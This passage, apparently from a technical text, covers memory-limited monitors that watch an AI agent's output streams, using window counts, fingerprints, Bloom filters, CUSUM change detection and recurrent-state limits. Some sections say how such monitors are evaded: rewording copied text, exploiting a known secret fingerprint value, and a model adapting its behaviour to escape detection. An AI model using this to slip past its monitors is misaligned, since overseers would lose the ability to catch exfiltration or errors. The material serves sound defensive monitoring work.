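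Another relaxation allows errors on near misses. A *sliding-window tester* must accept a window that satisfies the rule and flag one that would need at least a given number of changes, called the margin, to satisfy it. It may accept or flag any other window. With a suitable constant margin, on the order of log *n* bits are enough for every regular pattern. If the margin is a fixed fraction ε of the window's length and the tester can make random choices, on the order of 1/ε bits are enough, regardless of that length.

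However, the margin can make the guarantee useless. If the rule is that the oldest call in the window must have succeeded, changing one symbol makes any window satisfy it, so a tester with a margin of two may accept every window.

### Counting within a window

Counting tolerates error better, because a slightly wrong count can still be useful. Feng and Meng work out how much memory a monitor needs to keep the mean-square error of a count at or below E². The mean-square error is the squared error averaged over all the streams a source might produce, and the limit applies at every time after the first full window.

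Their source produces 0s and 1s. The first *n* bits are independent fair coin flips, and every later bit is a noisy copy of the bit *n* places earlier, flipped with a fixed probability of at least one quarter and less than one half. Any single window therefore looks like *n* fair coin flips, although successive windows are related. If E² is at most *cn* for some fixed *c* below 1/4, the smallest possible memory is of the order

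*n*/(1 + E²) + log₂ *n* bits.

The limit of 1/4 arises because a monitor with no memory can always report *n*/2, which has a mean-square error of *n*/4. The first term is the memory needed to update the count as the window moves. The monitor's successive estimates show roughly how many 1s were in each stretch that has just left the window, so its state must have contained that information. The logarithmic term is the memory needed to form the first count.

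For *n* = 10,000 and E = 10, the formula gives 10,000/101 + 13.3, or about 112. The theorem gives only the order of growth, with loose constants, so 112 is not a number of bits. For these values, the proof's explicit lower bound for the first term is zero bits.

Feng and Meng also describe a simple monitor whose memory can be calculated exactly. It divides the stream into blocks of 1,600 bits and stores the number of 1s in the current block and in each of the last seven complete blocks. The window usually begins partway through a block, and the monitor treats that block's 1s as evenly spread, so if a quarter of the block has left the window, it counts three quarters of the 1s. This estimate is the only source of error, and the mean-square error never exceeds 1,600/16 = 100. The stored counts have at most 1,600 × 1,601^7 possible states, which take 86 bits. The monitor also needs its position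 within the current block, which takes about ten more bits to store if no separate clock provides it.

This method doesn't quite reach the optimal order, because each block's count takes about log₂(16E²) bits. Feng and Meng reach it with a queue that stores rougher information about smaller blocks. For *n* = 10,000 and E = 10, it works as follows:

1. The monitor tracks the number of 1s minus the number of 0s. Over a block of 100 fair coin flips, this difference typically changes by about 10.
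2. At the end of each block, the monitor records the change in whole steps of 10 and carries the remainder into the next block, so that rounding errors do not build up.
3. It writes a change of *d* steps in |*d*| + 2 bits. Most changes are small, so most records take two or three bits.
4. The queue holds the latest 100 records in a fixed space of 1,434 bits, and the oldest record leaves when a new one arrives.
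5. If an unusually uneven stretch overflows the queue, the monitor empties it and reports 5,000 until it is full again. The remainder stays correct throughout, so the monitor recovers fully.

Including its other variables, this monitor takes 1,449 bits, compared with 86 for the simple one. Most of the queue's space is a reserve against overflow. With the published constants, the queue would take less space than the simple block counts only for E above about 10^18, so the block counts are the better choice.

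Both monitors depend on the coin-flip assumption. An agent's failures often come in bursts, for example when a service is down. If the first half of a block contains only failures and the second half none, the simple monitor's estimate is off by 400 when the first half has left the window. Feng and Meng therefore also consider monitors whose error stays within E on every possible stream:

| Requirement for a window of 10,000 | Memory, with a separate clock |
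|---|---|
| Exact count | 10,000 bits |
| Within 10 on every stream | Between 476 and 915 bits |
| Mean-square error of at most 100 on the coin-flip source | At most 86 bits |
| Mean-square error of 2,500 on the coin-flip source | None |

The 915-bit monitor stores one bit for each block of 11 symbols, recording whether the running total of 1s has passed another multiple of 11. The lower bound of 476 bits comes from windows made of stretches of 21 equal symbols. If two different windows of this kind led to the same state, adding enough 0s would make their counts differ by 21, and the monitor's single estimate could not be within 10 of both.

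Datar and colleagues showed in 2002 that on the order of (1/ε) log² *n* bits are enough to keep the count within a relative error of ε. This guarantee also holds on every stream.

### What it costs to store the whole output

Before giving up exact answers, the builder should calculate how much memory it would take to store the full output. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token takes 17 bits, so a million-token output takes about 2.1 MB. This is very little for one agent, but 10,000 agents running at once would need about 21 GB. A monitor that uses 86 bits per agent would need about 108 KB for all of them.

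Any approximate method that needs more than 17 bits per token therefore uses more memory than the text it summarises. It may still be worth using if it is faster than rereading the stored output after every token, which soon becomes impractical.

### Fingerprints for copied text

Suppose a monitor must flag an agent that sends out a complete copy of a confidential file. If the builder has the file in advance, the program can include it. A keyword automaton for a million-token file then needs only 20 bits of memory, although its program must contain the 2.1 MB of text. But if the agent opens the file during the run, the file is part of the stream, and any part of it that the monitor stores counts as memory.

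In 1987, Richard Karp and Michael Rabin published a method that replaces a text with a short number, its *fingerprint*. The monitor fixes a large prime *p* and picks a random number *r* below it. It treats tokens as numbers and starts with a fingerprint F of 0. For each new token *x*, it replaces F with the remainder of F·*r* + *x* after division by *p*. Equal texts always have equal fingerprints. Two different texts of length *m* share a fingerprint for at most *m* − 1 choices of *r*, so the probability of a false match is below *m*/*p*. With a 61-bit prime and a million tokens, this probability is less than one in a trillion.

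A fingerprint can also follow a moving window. With *p* = 101, *r* = 10 and the tokens 3, 1, 4, 1, the fingerprint of "3 1 4" is the remainder of 314, which is 11. To move one place, the monitor subtracts the 3's contribution of 300, multiplies by 10 and adds the new 1. This gives (11 − 300) × 10 + 1 = −2,889, which leaves the remainder 40, as does 141. Such rolling fingerprints save time, since each update takes a few operations however long the window is, but they don't save memory, because the monitor must still store the window's tokens to subtract each one as it leaves.

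Benny Porat and Ely Porat showed in 2009 how to avoid storing the window. Their method keeps fingerprints of the file's first 1, 2, 4, 8, … tokens, up to the full length. When a stretch of output matches one of these openings, its starting position becomes a candidate for that length. Once enough tokens have arrived to check the next opening, the monitor compares its fingerprint with that of the longer stretch of output. If they match, the candidate moves up to the next length; otherwise, the monitor drops it. The monitor doesn't need to store the output text, because it can calculate the fingerprint of any stretch from the running fingerprints at its two ends.

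Storing every candidate waiting at one length separately could still take a lot of memory. But if three or more copies of the same text start within a distance no longer than the text itself, they must be evenly spaced, so the monitor can store just the first candidate, the spacing and the number of candidates. A file of a million tokens has about 20 of these lengths. If each takes six 64-bit numbers, the total is about one kilobyte, compared with 2.1 MB for the file.

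However, the monitor recognises only exact copies of the complete file. If the agent changes one token or leaves out the last line, the final fingerprint doesn't match. A more useful monitor looks for shorter passages, but it has to compare the output with very many of them.

### Bloom filters for large collections

In 1970, Burton Bloom described the *Bloom filter*, a compact way to store a large collection. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the program uses several hash functions to turn the item into positions in the row, then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an item, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the item is definitely not in the collection, so the filter never misses a stored item. If all are 1, the item is probably in the collection, but the filter sometimes raises a false alarm because other items have set the bits of an item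 that was never added.

The filter is most efficient when half its bits are 1. With *h* hash functions, the probability of a false alarm is then 2^−*h*, and each item takes *h*/ln 2 bits, or about 1.44*h*.

Suppose a monitor checks every 20-token passage of an output against a million stored passages. An output of a million tokens contains about a million passages, so the builder must limit the error rate to 10^−8 per query to expect at most 0.01 false alarms per output. This requires about 27 hash functions and 38 bits per item, or 4.8 MB in total.

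If the stored passages are the overlapping passages of one earlier output, the filter is a poor choice. The text of that output contains all of them and takes 2.1 MB, less than half as much as the filter. Adding a hash table makes lookups fast, as they are with the filter. A table with 1.25 million slots of 20 bits, each holding a position in the text, takes about 3.1 MB. The text and table together take 5.2 MB, only slightly more than the filter, and the monitor can avoid all false alarms by checking every match against the text.

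The filter saves a lot of memory if the items have little text in common. A million unrelated passages of 20 tokens take 42.5 MB as text, but the filter still takes 4.8 MB because its size doesn't depend on the length of the items. At 38 bits per item, it is smaller than the text for items longer than two tokens. If the collection is fixed before the run, the filter also counts as part of the program, so each monitor only has to store the latest 20 tokens, or 340 bits, and thousands of monitors can share one filter.

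A builder can also use a smaller filter as a first check. With an error rate of 1% per query, the filter needs about 9.6 bits per item, or 1.2 MB in total. On its own, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms per output, but the monitor can check each match against a full copy on a slower disk. Only about 1% of harmless passages then need a disk lookup.

Small edits can still hide copied text, because changing one token alters up to 20 overlapping passages. A monitor will catch a long copy with occasional edits but can miss one in which every sentence is reworded.

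### Why repeats still take linear memory

An exact monitor for repeated identifiers needs one bit for each possible identifier, and letting the monitor make random choices does not reduce this by much. This follows from the same game as before, in which Alice sends Bob the monitor's state. Bob can find out whether a given invoice number was in Alice's part of the stream by adding that invoice and seeing whether the monitor flags a repeat.

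Jain and Nayak (2010), in *The space complexity of recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model*, study a version of this game in which Bob also knows every entry on Alice's list before the one he asks about. Their theorem implies that even with this help, if the error is a constant below one quarter, a single message from Alice must have a length proportional to that of her list. The same therefore holds for the memory of a repeat monitor. For a million possible invoice numbers and a 1% chance of error, the standard bound is about 919,000 bits, only about 8% less than the 1,000,001 bits of the exact monitor.

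Allowing errors does save memory if the identifiers are long and only a few of the possible ones occur. An exact monitor for up to 10,000 64-bit identifiers needs at least about 521,500 bits. To keep expected false alarms to 0.01 per output, a Bloom filter needs a false-positive rate of 10^−6 per query, which takes about 29 bits per identifier, or 288,000 bits in total. This is a little over half the exact monitor's minimum, but it still grows in proportion to the number of identifiers.

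The monitor needs far less memory if it only has to detect an agent that repeats many payments. It can use a hash function to select 1% of identifiers and ignore the rest, so it stores about 100 of the 10,000, which takes about 6,400 bits. It will probably miss a single repeated payment, but if the agent pays 500 different invoices twice, the probability that it misses all of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

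### Checking nested brackets with fingerprints

Fingerprints save far more memory on nesting. A monitor needs only a counter to check one kind of bracket, but with two kinds, an exact monitor must store the order of all open brackets. An output of *n* brackets may have *n*/2 open at once, so the monitor needs *n*/2 bits in the worst case, or 500,000 bits for a million brackets.

*Recognizing well-parenthesized expressions in the streaming model* (Magniez, Mathieu and Nayak, 2009) describes a randomised method that reads the output once and needs only on the order of √*n* log *n* bits. It never flags a correctly nested output, and it misses an error with probability at most 1/*n*^*c*, where the builder chooses the constant *c*.

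The monitor divides the output into blocks of √*n* brackets and handles each block with an ordinary stack. Brackets that open and close within the block cancel out, leaving closing brackets that match opening brackets in earlier blocks, followed by opening brackets that are still open. The monitor compresses these still-open brackets into two numbers, a fingerprint and a count, and puts the pair on a second stack.

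The fingerprint uses a random number α. A round bracket that opens at depth *h* adds α^*h*, and one that closes at depth *h* subtracts α^*h*. Square brackets don't change the fingerprint. As with text, the monitor keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. Each closing bracket updates the top pair on the second stack. When that pair's count reaches zero, its fingerprint should also be zero if the brackets match, because each round closing bracket cancels a round opening bracket at the same depth. If the fingerprint isn't zero, the monitor reports an error.

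For example, suppose each block has two brackets and the output begins with "( [". The round bracket opens at depth 1, so the monitor stores the fingerprint α and the count 2. If the next block is "] )", the round bracket closes at depth 1 and the monitor subtracts α, which leaves zero. If the next block is ") ]", the round bracket closes at depth 2 and the monitor subtracts α², which leaves α − α². This is zero only if α happens to be 0 or 1.

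For a million brackets and a miss probability of at most one in a million, each pair takes about 50 bits. There can be up to 1,000 pairs, so the monitor needs about 51,000 bits, including the current block. Larger blocks reduce the total because they leave fewer pairs to store, and each uncompressed bracket takes only one bit. With blocks of 7,000 brackets, there are at most 143 pairs and the total falls to about 15,000 bits. Balancing the memory for the pairs against the memory for the current block gives a total of the order of √(*n* log *n*), as Jain and Nayak report for the method. More kinds of bracket add little memory, because each bracket can be written as a short code of round and square ones.

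No method that reads the output once can do much better. Jain and Nayak prove that such a method needs at least the order of √*n* bits, even with a constant probability of error, and that *T* passes in the same direction reduce this at most by a factor of *T*. The hard outputs open a long series of brackets, close some of them down to an unpredictable depth, close one more bracket whose kind may be wrong, and then reopen what they closed. They repeat this many times before closing everything. To catch a wrong bracket immediately, the monitor would have to store the whole series. It could also catch the error when everything closes at the end, but then it would have to store all those depths.

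Reading the output backwards as well as forwards removes the difficulty. Magniez and colleagues show that one pass in each direction needs only on the order of (log *n*)² bits, or roughly 3,200 bits for a million brackets. This is possible for a program that audits stored outputs, but not for a live monitor.

Model outputs may contain a few harmless bracket errors. *Streaming algorithms for recognizing nearly well-parenthesized expressions* (2012) gives a one-pass method that tolerates up to *k* errors using memory of order *k* log *n* + √(*n* log *n*), so tolerating a few errors takes little extra memory.

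The one-pass method has two drawbacks. It may detect an error long after it occurred, because it checks a pair only when all the brackets in it have closed. The number α must also stay secret, since anyone who knows it can construct a badly nested text whose fingerprints are all zero. A plain stack has neither problem, and for two kinds of bracket it needs only one bit per open bracket plus a counter for the depth. For a million brackets, the fingerprints therefore save memory only if the nesting can go deeper than about 15,000 levels, which almost never happens in ordinary code and data files.

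## Accumulating weak evidence with a few states

Some patterns can't be detected from any single passage. A model might make factual errors in 5% of its sentences instead of the usual 1%, or use a certain phrase slightly more often than normal. One such sentence is only weak evidence, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence over a long output. It can do this with very few states, but a monitor with too few may need far more text to detect the pattern than any model will write.

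### Adding up the evidence

In the simplest version of the problem, the whole output comes from either a normal source or an altered one, and the probability of each symbol under each source is known. The *log-likelihood ratio* of a symbol is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the altered source to its probability under the normal source. It is positive if the symbol is evidence of alteration.

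Suppose a classifier labels each sentence as wrong or correct, and the altered source raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. A wrong sentence scores ln(0.05/0.01), or about +1.609, and a correct one scores ln(0.95/0.99), or about −0.041. One error therefore cancels the evidence from 39 correct sentences.

If the symbols are independent, the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, so the log-likelihood ratio of the whole output is the sum of the scores. Even a monitor with unlimited memory needs only this running sum. But the number of possible sums can grow with the length of the output, so a monitor with a fixed number of states can't distinguish them all.

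### The Hellman-Cover theorem

*Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) derives the lowest long-run error that a monitor with *m* states can achieve. The monitor applies the same update rule at every step, and the rule may use random choices. Let γ be the largest likelihood ratio of any symbol divided by the smallest. If both sources are equally likely at the start, the lowest possible error is 1/(1 + γ^((*m*−1)/2)).

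Take a coin that lands heads with probability *p* under one source and 1 − *p* under the other, with *p* above one half. Then γ = (*p*/(1 − *p*))², and the best limiting error is

1/(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*m*−1)).

For *p* = 0.55, the ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) is 11/9. To bring the error below 1%, this ratio raised to one less than the number of states must exceed 99. The 22nd power is about 83 and the 23rd is about 101, so the monitor needs 24 states, which fit in five bits. Using all 32 five-bit states would lower the error limit to 0.2%.

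The proof compares the share of time the monitor spends in each state under the two sources. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) explain the main step in their survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*. For each state, they divide the share under one source by the share under the other, and they list the states in order of this ratio. The ratio can grow by a factor of at most γ from one state to the next, because no single symbol carries more evidence than that. Over *m* states it can grow by a factor of at most γ^(*m*−1), which limits how well the monitor can separate the sources, whichever verdict is assigned to each state.

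The machine that approaches the limit is a modified *saturating counter*. A plain saturating counter has its states in a row, and moves up one state on heads and down one on tails unless it is already at the end of the row. The upper half of the states gives one verdict and the lower half gives the other. With 24 states and *p* = 0.55, the plain counter is wrong 8.3% of the time, because it spends much of its time near the middle.

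Hellman and Cover make the end states hard to leave. A counter at either end moves back with only a small probability δ when the contrary symbol arrives. It therefore spends nearly all its time at the two ends, where the evidence is strongest, and about 101 times as long at the right end as at the wrong one. With δ = 1/2,000, the error falls just below 1%. Smaller values of δ bring the error closer to the limit, but in general no machine reaches it.

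If there are more than two kinds of symbol, the counter moves only on the symbols that most strongly favor either source. If the sources are not symmetric, the two end states need different exit probabilities.

Altered outputs may also be rare. Hellman and Cover's general formula covers this case, with π₀ and π₁ as the initial probabilities of the two sources:

(2√(π₀π₁γ^(*m*−1)) − 1)/(γ^(*m*−1) − 1).

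It applies once γ^(*m*−1) is at least the ratio of the more likely source's probability to the less likely one's. If one output in 1,000 is altered, a monitor that always answers "normal" is wrong 0.1% of the time. For the coins above, no monitor with 18 or fewer states can have a lower error rate, and 24 states reduce it only to about 0.05%.

### The time it takes

The theorem describes long-run behavior, and the small exit probability makes the monitor slow. If the 24-state monitor starts in the middle, about one run in ten reaches the wrong end first, and those runs then take about 20,000 flips on average to reach the right end.

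A monitor with one more bit of memory can be much faster. It tracks the lead of heads over tails and gives a final verdict when either side is 23 ahead. This takes 47 states, which fit in six bits. Its error is also 0.98%, and it needs only about 225 flips on average, but it can't correct a wrong verdict.

Rare events make the problem worse. By the theorem, seven states, or three bits, are enough to tell a 1% error rate from a 5% rate with less than a 1% chance of being wrong. But the counter moves up on a wrong sentence and down on a correct one, so it can reach the top state only through a dense cluster of errors. Even at the 5% rate, getting there from the bottom state would take at least 55 million sentences on average.

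A monitor doesn't always need much more memory when the output's length is limited. *The Communication Complexity of the Coin Problem* (2026) discusses coins whose bias is just large enough to detect in *n* flips. Counting heads and tails exactly takes on the order of log *n* bits, and Braverman, Garg and Woodruff proved that no method can use a smaller order of memory. Hellman and Cover's formula gives the same order. Detecting that a coin lands heads with probability ½ + ε takes about 1/ε² flips, so 1/ε is about √*n*. The formula requires on the order of 1/ε states, which take about ½ log₂ *n* bits to store.

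For other patterns, too little memory makes the evidence practically useless. Berg and colleagues describe a result by Ran Raz about streams in which each item has *d* random bits and a check bit. The check bit records whether the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is odd, and the task is to find the set. A program that stores about *d*² bits needs about *d* items, because it can store the items as equations and solve for the set. Raz proved that a program with fewer than *d*²/25 bits of memory needs at least 2^(*d*/25) items. For *d* = 1,000, a program with fewer than 40,000 bits would need more than a trillion items.

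### Clocks, randomness and dependence

Hellman and Cover's result applies only to update rules that do not depend on the position in the stream. If the rule can also use a clock that does not count toward memory, three states are enough to make the error approach zero. An earlier four-state machine by Cover shows why a clock helps. Its state records the current verdict and whether the current run is unbroken. The machine alternates between testing for a run of heads and a run of tails, and changes its verdict only if a test succeeds. The required run length grows slowly, to about log₂ *i* in the *i*th pair of tests.

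For *p* = 0.55, the chance of success in the *i*th pair is about 1/*i*^0.86 for heads and 1/*i*^1.15 for tails. Because the heads probabilities add up to infinity and the tails probabilities to a finite number, runs of heads keep succeeding forever, while runs of tails eventually stop succeeding. The machine depends on a clock to supply the required run length, and Berg and colleagues exclude such machines because storing the clock would take unbounded memory.

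The theorem also allows random choices, which builders may want to avoid so they can replay a run exactly. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, calculated the plain counter's error without random choices. For the symmetric coins and an even number of states, the error is 1/(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(*m*/2)). The plain counter needs 46 states for a 1% error, or six bits instead of five. Hellman proved that for any given pair of sources, avoiding randomness requires at most a fixed number of extra bits, however low the target error.

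That fixed number depends on the sources and can be arbitrarily large. Hellman and Cover (1971) showed in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that for any number of states, there are pairs of sources for which every deterministic machine of that size does little better than guessing, while a randomised machine with two states is almost always right. A deterministic machine can make an unlikely move only by waiting for an unlikely sequence of symbols, and it needs states to track that sequence.

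To avoid detection, a model might vary its behaviour based on the monitor's past inputs. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) studies an adversary who knows all past symbols and monitor states and chooses the probabilities for each new symbol from a permitted range. Suppose the probability of heads is always at most 45% for a normal source and at least 55% for an altered one. The adversary then gains nothing by varying the probability, and 24 states still keep the long-run share of wrong verdicts below 1%. In general, the paper's bounds determine the number of states needed to within one. They don't cover an altered source that sometimes behaves normally, because its probabilities would then fall outside the permitted range.

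Independence between symbols is the hardest assumption to satisfy in text. Suppose every flip appears twice in the stream. The counter that stops at a lead of 23 now needs a lead of only 12 real flips, and its error rises from 1% to 8%. The correct score for a dependent stream uses the probability of each symbol given everything before it, so the second copy would score zero. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that monitors of language models should look for changes in these conditional probabilities. But to compute them, the monitor may have to store much more information about the past than a running sum.

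### A change partway through the output

An agent may work normally for hours before its error rate rises. The plain running sum detects this late because it has already accumulated strong evidence that the agent is working normally. After 10,000 sentences at a 1% error rate, the sum is about −247 on average. If the rate then rises to 5%, the sum takes about 6,000 more sentences to return to zero.

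E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM. The monitor never lets the sum fall below zero:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + *s*_t),

where *s*_t is the score of the new symbol and W starts at 0. It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold *h*. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) gives an equivalent rule, which is to raise the alarm when the scores of any stretch ending at the current symbol add up to at least *h*. The monitor therefore tests every possible starting point at once while storing a single number.

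The last position where W was zero is also an estimate of when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this to find where an attacker's addition to a prompt starts. Storing the position takes another 20 bits for an output of a million tokens.

Raising the threshold *h* makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains that if the scores are exact log-likelihood ratios and the symbols are independent, a threshold of ln A guarantees an average of at least A symbols before a false alarm. The average delay after a change is about *h*/D, where D is the average score per symbol after the change, or the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sources.

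For a rise from 1% to 5%, D = 0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.041, or about 0.0413. With A = 100,000, the threshold is ln(100,000), or about 11.51, and the delay is 11.51/0.0413, or about 280 sentences, of which about 14 are wrong. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A rise from 1% to 2%, with scores calculated for those rates, takes about 2,900 sentences.

More memory would not shorten this delay if the rates are known and the symbols are independent. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that CUSUM has nearly the shortest possible worst-case average delay when false alarms are rare. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that no method with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM.

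The builder has to guess the altered rate. If the scores are calculated for a rise to 5%, the sum grows on average only when the true rate is above about 2.5%. If the rate rises to just 2%, the sum still tends to fall, and the monitor raises an alarm only by chance. The builder should therefore calculate the scores for the smallest change that matters.

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) reports that the delay formula still holds for dependent symbols if the average log-likelihood ratio converges to a constant. The scores must then account for earlier symbols. If they don't, a single wrong figure copied into eight consecutive sentences adds 12.9 to the sum, which is enough to trigger the alarm on its own.

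A poor score can also make the monitor useless. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) tested an earlier running monitor on artificial token streams. Its score was the log-probability of each token plus the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures the model's uncertainty. The monitor raised alarms on 63% of healthy streams but on only 42% of those in which the model was stuck in a confident loop. Both terms are close to zero in such a loop, whether the token is right or wrong, so the monitor has almost nothing to accumulate.

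*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM to detect when a model starts to invent facts. With a learned score, it raised the alarm 11–13 tokens after the start, counting only the cases it caught. A linear classifier that judged each token separately took 31 tokens at the same false-alarm rate. But a CUSUM based on simple bell-curve distributions for 33 features took 41, so accumulating a badly fitted score was slower than judging each token separately.

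### Rounding the score

The sum W is a real number, so the builder has to round it to fit a fixed memory. For the change from 1% to 5%, an eight-bit monitor can add 36 for a wrong sentence and subtract 1 for a correct one. The exact ratio of the two scores is about 39 to 1. The rounded scores are the exact scores for a rise from 1% to 5.65%, divided by 0.0481.

The threshold has to use the same scale, so we divide 11.51 by 0.0481 and round up to 240. The monitor therefore needs only the values 0 to 239 and one flagged state, which fit in eight bits. *Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection* (2024) notes that for a large threshold, the delay is close to the threshold divided by the average increase per symbol after the change. Here the average increase is 0.05 × 36 − 0.95 × 1 = 0.85, so the delay is about 282 sentences. Rounding adds only a few sentences to the delay.

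A coarser scale can round the small negative score to zero. If the builder rounds both scores to the nearest 0.1, a wrong sentence scores +1.6 and a correct one scores 0. The sum then never falls, so the monitor raises a false alarm once normal output has produced eight wrong sentences, which takes about 800 sentences.

Random steps avoid this problem. A monitor can add 1 for each wrong sentence, subtract 1 for a correct one with probability 1/36, and raise the alarm at 7. It has eight states, so it needs three bits. A deterministic version would have to count 36 correct sentences before subtracting 1, which would bring the total back to about 250 states.

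| Monitor | Memory | Average sentences before a false alarm | Average delay at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of +36 and −1, alarm at 240 | 8 bits | More than 3 million | About 280 sentences |
| Steps of +36 and −1, alarm at 167 | 8 bits | More than 100,000 | Under 200 sentences |
| Steps of +1 and, at random, −1, alarm at 7 | 3 bits | About 106,000 | About 250 sentences |

The general guarantee is very cautious here. The threshold of 240 was meant to allow one false alarm per 100,000 sentences, but at these rates the average gap between false alarms is more than 3 million sentences. A builder who trusts the rates can lower the threshold to 167 and detect the change sooner.

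### Regimes that come and go

CUSUM is designed to detect a lasting change, but an agent's behaviour may alternate between good and bad periods, for example when a service it depends on keeps failing and recovering. A *hidden Markov model* can describe this behaviour. At each step, the agent is in one of several regimes that the monitor can't observe. The agent switches between regimes at random with fixed probabilities, and each regime produces symbols at its own rates.

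Feng and Meng give an example of a source that switches between two regimes, here called calm and troubled. At each step, the source stays in its current regime with probability 80%. It produces an alarm signal with probability 10% in the calm regime and 90% in the troubled one. The monitor stores its *belief*, the probability that the source will be in the troubled regime at the next step.

Suppose the belief that the current regime is troubled is 50%, and an alarm signal raises it to 90%. Since the regime may now switch, the belief for the next step is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. If the next symbol is not an alarm, the same calculation brings the belief down to 34%.

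This one number is enough to predict future symbols. The probability of any future event is the average of its probabilities in each regime, weighted by the belief. At a belief of 74%, the chance of an alarm signal at the next step is 69%, and the chance of at least one in the next two steps is 81%. A small relative error in the weights causes at most an equally small relative error in any of these probabilities, however far ahead the event is.

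Rounding the belief after every symbol might seem to cause errors that build up over a long output. They don't, because the monitor gradually forgets them. A new symbol multiplies the true odds and the stored odds by the same factor, so the difference between their logarithms stays the same. The possible switch of regime then moves both beliefs towards 50%, which reduces this difference to at most 60% of its previous size. If each rounding adds an error of at most η, the new error *e*′ satisfies

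*e*′ ≤ 0.6*e* + η,

so the error never exceeds 2.5η.

Feng and Meng choose η = 0.04 to keep every answer within about 10% of the exact one. After the first symbol, the belief always lies between 20% and 80%, and a grid over that range with the required spacing has 71 points. A separate state for the starting belief brings the total to 72. Only 29 of these states can occur, so the monitor needs five bits for outputs of any length. Any monitor with the same accuracy needs at least six states, or three bits.

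Feng and Meng prove that on the order of log(1/ε) bits are enough for a relative error of ε with any fixed number of regimes, if every regime can switch directly to every other. In their construction, halving the error with two regimes takes about one more bit, and each additional regime requires another stored number. For two regimes that differ in both their symbols and their switching probabilities, every method needs at least on the order of log(1/ε) bits.

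If a monitor simulates possible continuations one symbol at a time and rounds its belief after each symbol, the rounding errors add up. Feng and Meng's construction for this needs 257 states for 100 symbols and 3,139 for 10,000. The monitor can avoid this growth by picking a regime at random according to its belief, then simulating the switches from that regime exactly. This needs 31 states in total, which still fit in five bits.

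### When the past does not fade

The five-bit result depends on how quickly the source switches. If each regime lasts 1,000 steps on average, an error shrinks by only 0.2% per step, and the same construction has up to 69,070 states, which take 17 bits to store. If the troubled regime never ends, the guarantee no longer holds, because errors may stop shrinking and the belief can come arbitrarily close to certainty. CUSUM is better for such permanent changes.

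The guarantee also assumes that the builder knows the switching probabilities and the rates of each symbol. It limits only the error from rounding. If the model is wrong, for example because the troubled regime produces fewer alarm signals than the builder assumed, even a monitor that stores its beliefs perfectly can give bad answers.

The result fails most severely when old symbols become important again. An agent may read an instruction at the start of a task and act on it only thousands of steps later. The monitor must retain the exact content of that instruction because a later action may depend on it.

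The stream of noisy copies that Feng and Meng use for window counts shows how easily short-term tests can miss a monitor's need for memory. If each bit matches the one 512 places earlier with probability 51%, a monitor with no memory can predict the next bit almost as well as any other by giving both values a probability of one half. But the probability that the next 512 bits will all be 1s depends on the number of 1s in the last 512. To estimate that probability, a monitor needs a window count, which takes at least 102 bits of memory if the logarithm of the estimate must stay within 0.1 of the exact value on every stream.

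## What a neural monitor with a fixed-size state can hold

A neural network can learn from examples what to keep in its state, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. If a recurrent network carries a total of *d* numbers across all its layers from one token to the next, and each number has *b* bits, it is a finite automaton with at most 2^(*db*) states, or *db* bits of memory. Its trained weights don't count toward this memory because they are part of the program.

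The network's state of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits. Most rules about the order of events need only a few bits, but an exact monitor for repeats among a million invoice numbers needs about 15 times that much memory.

The same count limits how much text the network can recall. An arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits, so 65,536 bits can hold at most about 3,900 tokens. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove this limit for a network that must read random tokens and then reproduce them. Its output depends only on its state after the last token, so a network with K states can produce at most K different copies. For L tokens from a vocabulary of size D, the probability of an exact copy is therefore at most K/D^L. In this example, 3,945 tokens still fit in principle, but at 3,950 the probability of an exact copy is below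 one in 10^21.

### Why trained networks hold less

Counting bits assumes that the network can use every possible state. But two states that differ only in the last bit of one number usually lead to almost the same output, so the network can barely use the difference. The state also has to preserve each stored token through thousands of later updates. Hewitt and colleagues' networks for nested brackets come close to the theoretical limit, but their weights were constructed for a proof rather than learned in training.

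Jelassi and colleagues compared two recurrent designs, the LSTM and Mamba, with *transformers*, the usual design for language models. Mamba is a *state-space model*, which is a recurrent network with a simplified update that makes training faster. A transformer uses *attention*, which compares the current position with all earlier ones at each token and retrieves information from those that match. All the networks learned to copy random strings of up to 50 letters perfectly. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while the best transformer remained almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. Fifty random letters contain only 235 bits, so lack of space can't explain the failure.

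Large pretrained Mamba models showed the same weakness. Given a list of at least 70 names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Storing 70 ten-digit numbers takes about 2,300 bits. The Mamba models also copied ordinary text better than text with its words shuffled. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so it takes fewer bits to store. At 300 tokens of shuffled text, even the largest Mamba model never produced an exact copy.

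A further experiment is more encouraging for monitoring. The network had to find a short sequence in a string and report what followed it. When the sequence was given after the string, the network had to store the whole string, and the recurrent designs did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the sequence was given first, the recurrent designs only had to store that sequence and wait for a match, and they stayed perfect on longer strings. Monitoring for a banned phrase is like this easier task, while recognising text the agent read earlier in the run is like the harder one.

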